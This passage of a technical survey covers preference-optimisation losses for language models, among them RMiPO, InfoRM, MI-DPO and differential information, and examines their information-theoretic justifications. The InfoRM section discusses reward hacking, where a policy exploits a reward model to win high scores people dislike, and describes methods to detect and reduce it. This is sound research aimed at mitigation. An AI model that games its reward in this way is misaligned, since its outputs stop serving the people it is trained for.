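The required lead is largest when the chosen response is no more specific to the prompt than the rejected one, which gives such pairs more weight in training. When $\Delta=1$, the lead has dropped 63% of the way to its minimum. RMiPO uses PMI to control how strongly the loss acts on each pair, not as a quantity to maximise.

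On AlpacaEval 2, RMiPO's length-controlled win rates were 0.8 to 6.0 points higher than SimPO's across four models. Its margin over SimPER, which has no hyperparameters to tune, ranged from −0.1 to +0.6 points. RMiPO took 6.75 hours to train, compared with almost 8 for DPO and 6.17 for SimPO. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, removing the PMI signal lowered the IFEval score from 69.1 to 67.6, so the signal seems to have helped slightly.

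### InfoRM: a reward model that discards information

RLHF can fail when the policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, a problem called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this problem to reward models that rely on irrelevant features of the training data, and limits how much information from the text the reward model can use.

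An encoder, made from a language model, turns each prompt and response into a list of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A small network then computes the reward from these numbers. Let $T$ be the text of both responses with their prompt, $S$ its representation and $B$ the preference label. The objective is

$$\max\; I(S;B)-\lambda\,I(T;S|B),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term is the information that the representation carries about the preference. The second is the information about the text that remains once the preference is known, which InfoRM treats as irrelevant. Training the encoder changes both quantities, but $I(S;B)$ can never exceed $I(T;B)$, because the representation comes only from the text.

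Neither term is easy to compute, so Miao and colleagues bound them in opposite directions. For the first, they use the logistic likelihood of an ordinary reward model, which gives a lower bound once we add $\log 2$, as with the DPO loss. For the second, they start from $I(T;S|B)=I(T;S)-I(S;B)$, so it is at most $I(T;S)$. This in turn is at most the average KL divergence from the encoder's output distribution to any fixed distribution $r$. The quantity to maximise for each pair is therefore

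$$\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S_w|y_w)\,\|\,r\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S_l|y_l)\,\|\,r\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the rewards computed from the noisy representations $S_w$ and $S_l$, and $r$ is a Gaussian centred on zero. Each encoder output also depends on the prompt. If $r$ has unit variance, a dimension that does not depend on the text adds nothing to the penalty, while shifting its mean by 1 adds half a nat. The encoder should therefore keep a feature only if it improves label prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

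An ordinary reward model also learns a representation that predicts preferences, but InfoRM adds the penalty. The penalty removes features that don't predict the labels, but it doesn't distinguish predictive features that people value from those they don't. In the earlier example, length carried 0.131 nats of information about the preference, so a reward model with this bottleneck could still learn to favour long responses.

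Miao and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation, using a larger reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses. They flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data and trained smaller reward models on each version. When they optimised a policy against the standard reward model, that model's scores kept rising while the larger model's scores eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, with or without the flipped labels. A KL penalty on the policy also helped the standard model up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger values reduced performance, and InfoRM did better at every setting tested.

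They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences for dialogue and summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' responses, with each pair shown in both orders. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Alternative to InfoRM | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 45.1–23.5 | 70.4–11.6 |
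| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 38.5–26.3 | 68.6–9.8 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 37.3–24.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM (averaged model weights) | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 30.3–29.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, though it was almost level with WARM on AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the dialogue training data. Adding InfoRM to an ensemble or to WARM also improved the results.

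The compressed representation also helped to detect overoptimisation. GPT-4 flagged responses that were excessively cautious, repetitive or off the point, and most of these lay far from the responses that the model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues built an index from this distance. It groups the responses given after reinforcement learning into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest earlier response, and adds up the distances weighted by cluster size. During training on helpful dialogue, the index rose sharply between steps 600 and 700 with the standard reward model but stayed low with InfoRM. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found the same separation with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the original responses. GPT-4 again identified the overoptimised responses, so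 both results depend on its ability to recognise them.

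## The log-ratio to the reference model as information cost and information gain

The log-ratio inside the implicit reward, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has an information-theoretic meaning independent of the logistic loss. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL term in RLHF, which penalises the policy for the information that separates it from the reference model. For a single response, the log-ratio measures how strongly the response indicates some event, such as a reader's approval.

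### A penalty on mutual information

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, start from the RLHF objective but replace the reference model with a prior $\zeta(y)$, a distribution over responses that ignores the prompt. They then optimise the prior together with the policy:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\zeta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\zeta)\big].$$

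The reward does not involve $\zeta$, so the best prior is the one that makes the penalty smallest. A textbook lemma shows that this smallest penalty is the mutual information between prompt and response. Let $m(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,\pi(y|x)$ be the distribution of the policy's responses across all prompts. Split $\log(\pi/\zeta)$ into $\log(\pi/m)+\log(m/\zeta)$ and average each part:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\zeta)\big]=I(X;Y)+\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,\zeta).$$

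The last term is never negative and is zero when $\zeta=m$. What remains is the objective $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,I(X;Y)$.

The information term here has the opposite sign to the one in objectives such as SAMI and MIPO, which train a policy to give responses that reveal more about their constitutions or prompts. This objective subtracts $\beta$ for every nat that a response reveals about its prompt. The penalty is zero if the policy gives the same response to every prompt and large for a response that fits only one prompt, so the policy should give such a response only if the reward outweighs the penalty.

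Tutunov and colleagues point out that this is the problem of rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of lossy compression. Shannon asked how much information a channel must carry to keep the average error below a given level. Here the policy is the channel, the prompt is its input, the response is its output, and a low reward counts as a large error. As $\beta$ rises, the policy can tailor its replies less to each prompt, and at high $\beta$ a few stock replies have to serve every prompt.

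Changing the prior also removes a safeguard. The prior $m$ comes from the policy's own output, so unlike the reference model, it can't keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. If the policy collapsed onto one meaningless answer that the reward model scored highly, its information cost would be zero.

### The MI-DPO loss

For a fixed prior, the derivation of DPO works as before, with $\zeta(y)$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, and gives the loss that Tutunov and colleagues call MI-DPO:

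$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\zeta(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

This corresponds to a penalty on mutual information only if $\zeta$ equals the policy's own marginal $m$. Tutunov and colleagues instead suggest minimising the loss over both $\pi_\theta$ and $\zeta$, and observe that the result can't be worse than with any fixed prior. If the policy is flexible enough, however, the result can't be better either. For any prior that gives every response nonzero probability, a policy proportional to $\zeta(y)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$ reproduces any set of scores $s$. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same for every such prior and can't be used to choose between them, although different priors lead to different policies. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether learning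 the prior helps in practice.

### One formula for eight methods

Tutunov and colleagues mainly use the prior to unify existing methods. By choosing $\zeta$ suitably, they recover DPO and seven of its variants. In this table, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $c$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are constants.

| Method | Prior, up to a constant factor | Depends on the current policy | Depends on which response won |
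|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\vert x)$ | No | No |
| DICE (repeated rounds of DPO) | The previous round's policy | No | No |
| R-DPO (corrects for length) | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\vert x)\,e^{-c\vert y\vert}$ | No | No |
| Entropy-controllable DPO | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\vert x)\,\pi_\theta(y\vert x)^{1-\eta}$ | Yes | No |
| TDPO (adds a KL term per token) | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\vert x)\,e^{-\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_t(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)}$ | Yes | No |
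| SparsePO (learns which tokens matter) | $\pi_\theta(y\vert x)$ times masked token terms | Yes | No |
| TIS-DPO (weights tokens by importance) | $\pi_\theta(y\vert x)$ times weighted token terms | Yes | Yes |
| SimPO | $\pi_\theta(y\vert x)^{1-1/\vert y\vert}\,e^{\pm\gamma/2\beta}$ | Yes | Yes |

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't preserve the link to mutual information. The lemma requires a prior that does not depend on the prompt, but every prior in the table depends on it. If the prior may depend on the prompt, the policy itself is the prior that minimises the penalty, $\zeta(y|x)=\pi(y|x)$, and the penalty is zero. DPO's fixed reference model keeps the penalty above zero, but the penalty is then an ordinary KL divergence rather than $I(X;Y)$.

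SimPO is even harder to fit into this framework. Its reward is $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's by at least $\gamma$ before the predicted preference passes one half. To produce this margin, the prior must be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones, apart from its other terms. The same response then can't be chosen in one pair and rejected in another for the same prompt, which rules out training on all six pairs from a ranking of four responses.

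The derivation also treats the prior as fixed while it optimises the policy, which is wrong when the prior contains the policy. With SimPO's prior and no required lead, solving the maximisation exactly gives

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y|x)+1\big)+\text{a function of }x.$$

The extra $\beta/|y|$ doesn't cancel when the two responses differ in length, but its effect is tiny in practice. With $\beta=2$ and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, it changes the margin by 0.01. In entropy-controllable DPO, the corresponding extra term is the same for every response, so it cancels.

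Recovering a loss in this way is weak evidence of a common principle, because the method works for any score $s$, even the number of commas in a response. Setting $\zeta=\pi_\theta\,e^{-s/\beta}$ recovers the loss $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$. CPO and ORPO fall outside the formula only because they add a fine-tuning term, and Tutunov and colleagues say that covering them would require further constraints.

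A prior is more informative when it is a fixed distribution that someone could have chosen in advance. R-DPO's prior is the reference model with long responses made less probable, which directly explains why the method shortens answers.

### What the ordinary KL penalty limits

The lemma does give the ordinary KL penalty a meaning if we replace the prompt with the preference data. Let $D$ be the preference dataset, which is random because other labellers would have made other choices. Training on $D$ produces a policy $\pi_D$, which then responds to a new prompt drawn independently of $D$. For each prompt, the reference model can act as the prior:

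$$\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]=I(Y;D|X)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi_D\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $\bar\pi_D$ is the average of the policies that the possible datasets would produce. The last term is never negative, so the average KL divergence is an upper bound on the information that a response carries about the preference data, given the prompt. The reference model may depend on the prompt here, because the prompt is given throughout.

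If the policy is on average 10 nats from the reference model, a response reveals at most 10 nats (14.4 bits) about the data. These limits add up across responses to different prompts, so a thousand responses could reveal up to 10,000 nats. The penalty therefore limits how much information about the data each response reveals, but not how much the weights store.

The bound requires a reference model that doesn't depend on $D$, but the reference is sometimes fine-tuned on the chosen responses. A policy identical to such a reference would have a KL divergence of zero, yet its responses could repeat the dataset word for word. In that case, the bound covers only what a response reveals about $D$ beyond what the reference model already reveals.

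DPO doesn't compute a KL penalty during training. Its loss depends on stored responses, and the trained policy can end up further from the reference model than the ideal solution. The bound still holds, but with the trained policy's actual divergence.

### An example with three responses

Suppose half of all prompts come from beginners and half from experts, and a model can answer each with a short, medium or long explanation. The reference model gives beginners a short answer 50% of the time, a medium one 30% and a long one 20%. It gives experts a short answer 20% of the time, a medium one 30% and a long one 50%. But beginners approve of 20% of short answers, 40% of medium ones and 90% of long ones, while experts approve of 90%, 40% and 20%.

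If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of approval and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy under the ordinary KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by the chance of approval, then normalises. For beginners, the products are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.18, which sum to 0.40, so the probabilities are 25%, 30% and 45%. The table compares this policy with the reference model and with the best policy under the penalty on mutual information.

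| | Short, medium and long answers to beginners (%) | Approval (%) | KL from reference (nats) | $I(X;Y)$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50, 30, 20 | 40 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Best under KL penalty | 25, 30, 45 | 57.5 | 0.192 | 0.029 |
| Best under information penalty | 18, 0, 82 | 77 | 0.969 | 0.219 |

The two penalties rank the first two policies in opposite orders. The new policy has a KL divergence of 0.192 nats from the reference model, but its mutual information between prompt and response is lower than the reference model's because its responses to beginners and experts are more alike.

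The policy in the last row is not tied to the reference model, so it moves much further from it. Its best prior gives short and long answers 50% each and medium ones 0%. Its responses also carry more information about their prompts than the reference model's do, because the extra reward exceeds the penalty on the extra information.

The example also illustrates the bound on information about the data. Suppose the model is trained on one of two equally likely datasets, one that leads to the policy in the second row and one that shows no preference and leaves the model unchanged. The average KL divergence from the reference model is 0.096 nats. Of this, 0.046 nats is the information a response carries about which dataset was used, and the remaining 0.050 nats is the KL divergence of the average policy from the reference model.

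### The log-ratio as evidence

In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is better viewed as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, and the reward supplies the evidence. Let $A$ be the event that a reader approves of the response. If we sample from the reference model and keep only the approved responses, Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

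$$\pi(y|x,A)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,P(A|x,y)}{P(A|x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{\pi(y|x,A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\log\frac{P(A|x,y)}{P(A|x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the response and approval, given the prompt. In MIPO, the corresponding event is that the response was written for this particular prompt.

For beginners in the example, the overall chance of approval under the reference model is 0.40. The ratios are $0.2/0.4=0.5$ for short answers, 1 for medium and 2.25 for long, and their logarithms are −0.69, 0 and 0.81. A long answer is therefore evidence of approval, a short one is evidence against it, and a medium one is neutral. The average of these logarithms, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, is 0.192 nats, which equals the KL cost in the table. This is both the information cost of departing from the reference model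 and the information gained from learning that the reader approved.

This average covers only responses that readers approve of. Averaging over disapproved responses as well gives the mutual information, $I(Y;A|X)=0.156$ nats.

Any reward with an upper limit $r_{\max}$ defines an event of this kind. If we draw responses from the reference model and accept each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, the accepted responses follow the optimal policy for that reward. Lowering $\beta$ amounts to counting the same evidence more times, as if more readers had to approve independently. In the example, halving $\beta$ to 0.5 squares each chance of approval, which is equivalent to requiring two readers to approve, and the policy for beginners becomes 9% short, 21% medium and 70% long. With $\beta=0.1$, ten readers would have to approve, and 99.95% of answers are long.

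Approval differs from the chosen flag $C$, which also depends on the other response in the pair. Suppose labellers compare pairs of responses to beginners, drawn from the reference model, according to the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards. Then 39% of the chosen responses are short, 33% medium and 29% long. DPO with $\beta=1$ would recover the split of 25% short, 30% medium and 45% long. Imitating the chosen responses would move the policy less, as in the earlier example with two labelled reference draws.

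### The differential information distribution

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, reverse the Bayesian argument. They take two policies, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi$, and ask what evidence would turn the first into the second. The evidence is an event $A$ that satisfies two conditions. The chance of $A$ depends only on the response and not on which model wrote it, and conditioning $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on $A$ gives $\pi$. The differential information distribution (DID) is the distribution of responses given $A$ for someone who starts with no preference among possible responses. With the prompt left out of the notation, it equals the normalised ratio of the two policies:

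$$q_{\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y)=\frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

For beginners, the ratios 0.5, 1 and 2.25 add up to 3.75, so the DID is 13% short, 27% medium and 60% long. These percentages are the chances of approval, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, rescaled to sum to one. The DID therefore describes what readers like, regardless of how often the reference model produces each length.

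Won and colleagues prove that a suitable event exists for any two policies that give every response nonzero probability. The existence of a DID therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. If training made a model write ungrammatical sentences, for example, its DID would favour them.

### When the log-ratio reward is the right one

Won and colleagues use the DID to explain why DPO's reward has the form it does. Suppose the chosen responses are samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the rejected ones are independent samples from another distribution $\pi_l$, and $\pi^*$ is the policy we want. Their condition is a power law between two DIDs:

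$$q_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l}(y)\;\propto\;q_{\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y)^{\beta}.$$

So the change from rejected to reference responses must point in the same direction as the change from reference to target, though its size may differ. As in the earlier case of a strong and a weak model, the log-odds that $y_1$ is the chosen response equal the value of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)$ at $y_1$ minus its value at $y_2$. Under the power law, this equals the same difference for $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO fits this expression with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, so its loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. Won and colleagues prove that the log-ratio reward is the only one with this property, up to an additive constant. With $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ as the reward and $\beta=1$, for instance, the policy would converge to the DID instead of the target.

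Solving the condition for $\pi_l$ gives the ideal source of rejected responses:

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

In the example with $\beta=1$, this source would give beginners 72% short answers, 22% medium and 6% long. The odds of a long answer over a short one are then 0.089 for rejected responses, 0.4 for the reference model and 1.8 for the target, so each step multiplies the odds by 4.5. The formula bears on a practical dispute over whether rejected responses should be very different from the chosen ones or only slightly worse. According to Won and colleagues, the difference should match the change that training is meant to produce. Using the formula requires knowing the target policy, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

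The uniqueness result shows that the reward must have the form $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ only if preferences reflect that ratio. If preferences reflected $\pi^*$ itself, the same argument would single out $\beta\log\pi_\theta$. The result also applies only to the reward, not to the logistic loss. Kim, Bae and colleagues, in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, likewise treat DPO as estimating a probability ratio that identifies the target policy, and they derive a family of losses that can match that ratio.

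The power law doesn't restrict the data much. For any rejected distribution $\pi_l$ that gives every response nonzero probability, the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$ satisfies it. The condition therefore identifies DPO's target, which may not be sensible. With the rejected responses from the example and $\beta=0.1$, the target odds would favour long answers by more than a million to one.

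To test the theory, Won and colleagues created an artificial problem with 32 possible responses and sampled the chosen and rejected ones to satisfy the condition exactly. DPO came closest to the target policy, ahead of SLiC, ORPO, SimPO and Cal-DPO. A policy trained with $\log\pi_\theta$ as its reward converged to the DID. Both results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that real preferences satisfy the condition, because the experimenters built it into the data.

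For evidence from real data, they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, a set of synthetic instructions. They compared the rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $\beta\log\pi_\theta$ at four values of $\beta$, using a separate reward model to score responses to 1,000 test prompts. The log-ratio gave higher scores, which they interpret as a sign that the preferences encode differential information. A simpler explanation is that the reference model keeps the policy close to fluent text. Chen and colleagues had also found that removing the reference model from InfoNCA sharply lowered quality.

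### Ordered policies

Other methods, such as SLiC, SimPO and CPO, train the policy to increase the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Won and colleagues call this difference the log-margin, and claim that ordering policies by it amounts to assuming the power law. Their theorem states that the power law holds if and only if two conditions are equivalent: the log-margin of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is much larger than that of $\pi_l$, and the log-margin of $\pi^*$ is much larger than that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

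The power law implies the ordering, because it makes one difference in log-margins $\beta$ times the other, but the ordering doesn't imply the power law. When both differences are large, both preference probabilities are close to 1, and in the attempted proof of the converse this is taken to mean that the underlying rewards must match. But a reward gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and a gap of 30 gives one even closer to 1, so nearly equal probabilities don't imply nearly equal gaps.

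A counterexample needs only three responses. Let $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)$ be 0, 10 and 20 for the three, and let $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be 0, 10 and 40, each up to an additive constant that normalises the probabilities. Both log-ratios rank the responses in the same order with large gaps, but the gap between the first two responses requires $\beta=1$ and the gap between the last two requires $\beta=1/3$, so no single $\beta$ fits both. Methods that increase the log-margin therefore rely on an ordering, a much weaker assumption than a power law.

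### Entropy and falling likelihoods

Won and colleagues also connect the DID to the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses under DPO. They suggest that when the DID has a higher entropy than the reference model, learning it spreads probability more widely and takes some away from the chosen responses. When the DID has a lower entropy, learning it should concentrate probability on responses that were already likely. Instructions that call for many different qualities would produce a higher-entropy DID, and factual questions a lower-entropy one. They describe the argument as qualitative.

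The example with three responses contradicts this claim. For beginners, the DID has an entropy of 0.93 nats, below the reference model's 1.03, so the policy should become more concentrated, but its entropy rises to 1.07 nats. In the comparisons described earlier, the chosen responses also lose 0.035 nats of log-probability on average, while the rejected ones lose 0.333. If training changed nothing, every ratio would be 1 and the DID would have the highest possible entropy, $\log 3=1.10$ nats. A high-entropy DID is therefore not a reliable sign that a policy has spread out.

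The uniqueness theorem assumes that the chosen responses are samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. By the argument given for InfoPO, their average log-probability must then fall for any target that differs from the reference model, so the entropy of the DID isn't needed to explain the fall. The revised version of the paper, *Differential Information Distribution* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025), attributes changes in likelihood to the power law and uses entropy mainly to explain which abilities improve.

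The evidence about abilities comes from comparing DPO with DPO-PG, a method that Won and colleagues designed to raise the likelihood of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. Each DPO-PG update follows the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, minus any part that would make the rejected responses more likely. The table shows results for Mistral-7B trained on Magpie-Pro and on Magpie-G27, whose responses come from the larger model Gemma-2-27B. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult prompts.

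| Method | DID entropy, Magpie-Pro (nats) | Arena-Hard, Magpie-Pro (%) | DID entropy, Magpie-G27 (nats) | Arena-Hard, Magpie-G27 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 426 | 18.5 | 463 | 30.0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 236 | 23.4 | 434 | 27.7 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.05$ | 376 | 22.4 | 421 | 27.0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.02$ | 334 | 20.1 | 651 | 25.4 |
| DPO-PG | 264 | 19.6 | 324 | 24.0 |

DPO-PG has a low DID entropy and mostly scores below DPO, as the theory predicts. Among the DPO runs, however, runs with higher entropy don't tend to score better. On each dataset, the run with the highest entropy has the lowest win rate. The best run on Magpie-Pro has the lowest entropy, although Won and colleagues mark that estimate as a possible outlier. The 95% confidence intervals on the win rates are about ±2 points, so some of the differences between runs could be noise.

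With Gemma-2-9B, the gap between the methods was larger on Magpie-Pro, where DPO scored 33.8% to 36.7% and DPO-PG scored 24.9%. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, DPO-PG did better than DPO with both models. Won and colleagues report this result as a mean reciprocal rank, which reflects the order of the methods but not the size of the differences.

The two methods differ in more than entropy. DPO-PG never pushes down the rejected responses, and when the two gradients don't conflict, it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The pattern of better factual answers and lower win rates resembles InfoPO's test results for ORPO and CPO, which have a fine-tuning term. Changing the entropy of the DID while keeping the update rule the same would better test whether entropy matters.

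## Whether information maximisation explains what preference training does

A loss can be a valid bound on mutual information and still work for a different reason. Research on image representations raised this doubt before DPO existed, and studies of DPO have since given more reasons for it.

### Tighter bounds and better models

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves. They trained an encoder for each half to raise an InfoNCE or NWJ estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. They then used a linear classifier to recognise the digit from the top half's representation alone. A linear classifier given the raw pixels instead was right about 85% of the time.

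In one experiment the encoders were invertible, so the original half-image could be recovered exactly from its representation. The mutual information was therefore the same whatever the encoders' parameters, yet both its estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose during training. The experimenters also trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the digits hard to classify. Accuracy fell below the level achieved with raw pixels, although the mutual information was again unchanged. The amount of shared information therefore can't explain why one representation was more useful than another.

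A tighter bound did not help either. A neural-network critic that took both representations as input gave the tightest NWJ bound, but the encoders trained with it gave barely better accuracy than the raw pixels. The simplest critic, a weighted product of the two representations, gave the loosest bound and the best accuracy. In another test, Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a plain one to the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoder gave clearly better accuracy, although both reach about 94% when trained directly on the digit labels.

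Ryu and colleagues also found that their anchor class gave the most accurate estimates on a benchmark of Gaussian variables, images and text embeddings with known information of 2 to 10 bits, but did not improve the features of an image encoder. They then tried a version based on the spherical score, a different way of grading predicted probabilities that has the same ideal solution. A classifier using the resulting features was right only 4.3% of the time on a task with 100 classes, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary anchored loss. A loss's optimum is therefore a poor guide to the features it produces when training doesn't get close to that optimum.

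These results don't transfer directly to language models. In representation learning, people usually discard the critic and keep the encoder. In DPO, they keep the policy, which supplies the critic. A tighter bound on held-out pairs means the policy predicts human choices better, which is a real improvement in the model they keep. But people use the policy to write responses, which is a different task from predicting choices between stored ones.

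There is some direct evidence that responses can get worse while the information objective is still improving. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and used a GPT-4 judge to measure its win rate on 500 responses at different points in training. The win rate rose at first and later fell, while the loss on test pairs was still going down, which means the bound on the information in the label was still tightening. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suspect that once the policy is far from the reference model, increasing the margin damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. They tested only one model and one dataset, but the image experiments would lead one to expect this kind of failure.

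### How much information a sample can certify

The sample size also limits how large a lower bound on mutual information can be established from data. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and, whatever the distribution, returns a number that is below the true mutual information with 99% probability. They prove that, for $N\ge 50$, this number is at most $2\ln N+5$ nats with probability at least 96%.

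The difficulty comes from very rare events, which can dominate the average of $e^f$ in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. An event with probability at most $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in $N$ samples. A procedure that must be reliable for every distribution has to allow for events absent from its sample, which limits how much information it can report.

For the 61,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, the theorem limits the information that can be certified to 27 nats. A preference label carries at most 0.693 nats, so the limit does not prevent measuring the information in labels. It matters more for the information between prompts and whole responses, where certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

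A related theorem shows that even someone who knows the distribution $p$ exactly, but has only $N$ samples from $q$, can't reliably certify that $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is above $\ln N$. The NWJ objective behind InfoPO bounds the KL divergence between chosen and rejected responses. With 61,000 rejected responses, no one could reliably certify a divergence above 11 nats, and the true divergence between two distributions over long texts could easily be larger.

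The best reply is that training needs a useful gradient, not an accurate estimate of mutual information. InfoPO and MIO take their losses from the NWJ and Jensen–Shannon estimators because the gradients are gentler or steadier, and neither method has to output an amount of information. The experiments with invertible encoders support this defence, because the gradient of the estimate improved the representation even though the gradient of the true mutual information was zero. However, this defence implies that the model improved for some reason other than a rise in information.

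### Different policies with the same bound

Even a perfectly tight bound does not determine the policy. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.2 and all other responses together 0.6. The data contain only comparisons between A and B. The table compares two policies, with $\beta=1$ and no averaging over tokens. For simplicity, each policy multiplies the probabilities of all the other responses by a single factor.

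| | Probabilities of A, B and others | DPO loss | InfoPO loss | MIO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.693 | 2.61 | 1.39 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.562 | 2.23 | 1.32 | 0.052 |
| Second policy | 0.03, 0.01, 0.96 | 0.562 | 3.86 | 2.38 | 0.364 |

Both policies triple the odds of A over B, so they have the same DPO loss, which is the lowest possible. The bound equals the true information of 0.131 nats. But the first policy makes the preferred response more likely, while the second almost stops producing either response and moves nearly all of its probability to text that nobody has judged.

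$\beta$ can't be inferred from the bound either. When $\beta=0.1$, the same margin requires the 59,049-fold rise in the odds of A over B noted earlier, but when $\beta=1$ it requires only a threefold rise.

Part of this problem comes from the data, because comparisons between A and B don't show how good the other responses are. An ordinary RLHF reward model trained on the same comparisons would have the same limitation. A few dozen comparisons between A and one of the other responses would be enough to tell which policy is closer to the truth, since the first implies that A should win 60% of the time and the second implies 9%. But a language model has so many possible responses that no dataset can compare more than a tiny fraction of them.

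The choice of estimator also matters, which favours the information-theoretic approach. The InfoPO and MIO losses come from estimators that fix the critic's overall level, which InfoNCE leaves free. In the table, both losses are lower for the first policy than for the reference model, and much higher for the second.

### When people always agree

If people always prefer A to B, the pair carries a full bit of information about the label. The bound approaches one bit as the margin grows but never reaches it. This table shows what each improvement in the bound requires when $\beta=0.1$.

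| Margin | Bound (bits) | Increase in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | 22,000-fold |
| 2 | 0.817 | $4.9\times10^{8}$-fold |
| 5 | 0.990 | $5.2\times10^{21}$-fold |
| 10 | 0.9999 | $2.7\times10^{43}$-fold |

Raising the margin from 5 to 10 adds only a hundredth of a bit but multiplies the odds by another $5\times10^{21}$.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). If people always prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by the exponential of the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so it gives B a probability of zero for every finite $\beta$, and the KL penalty has no effect on this choice.

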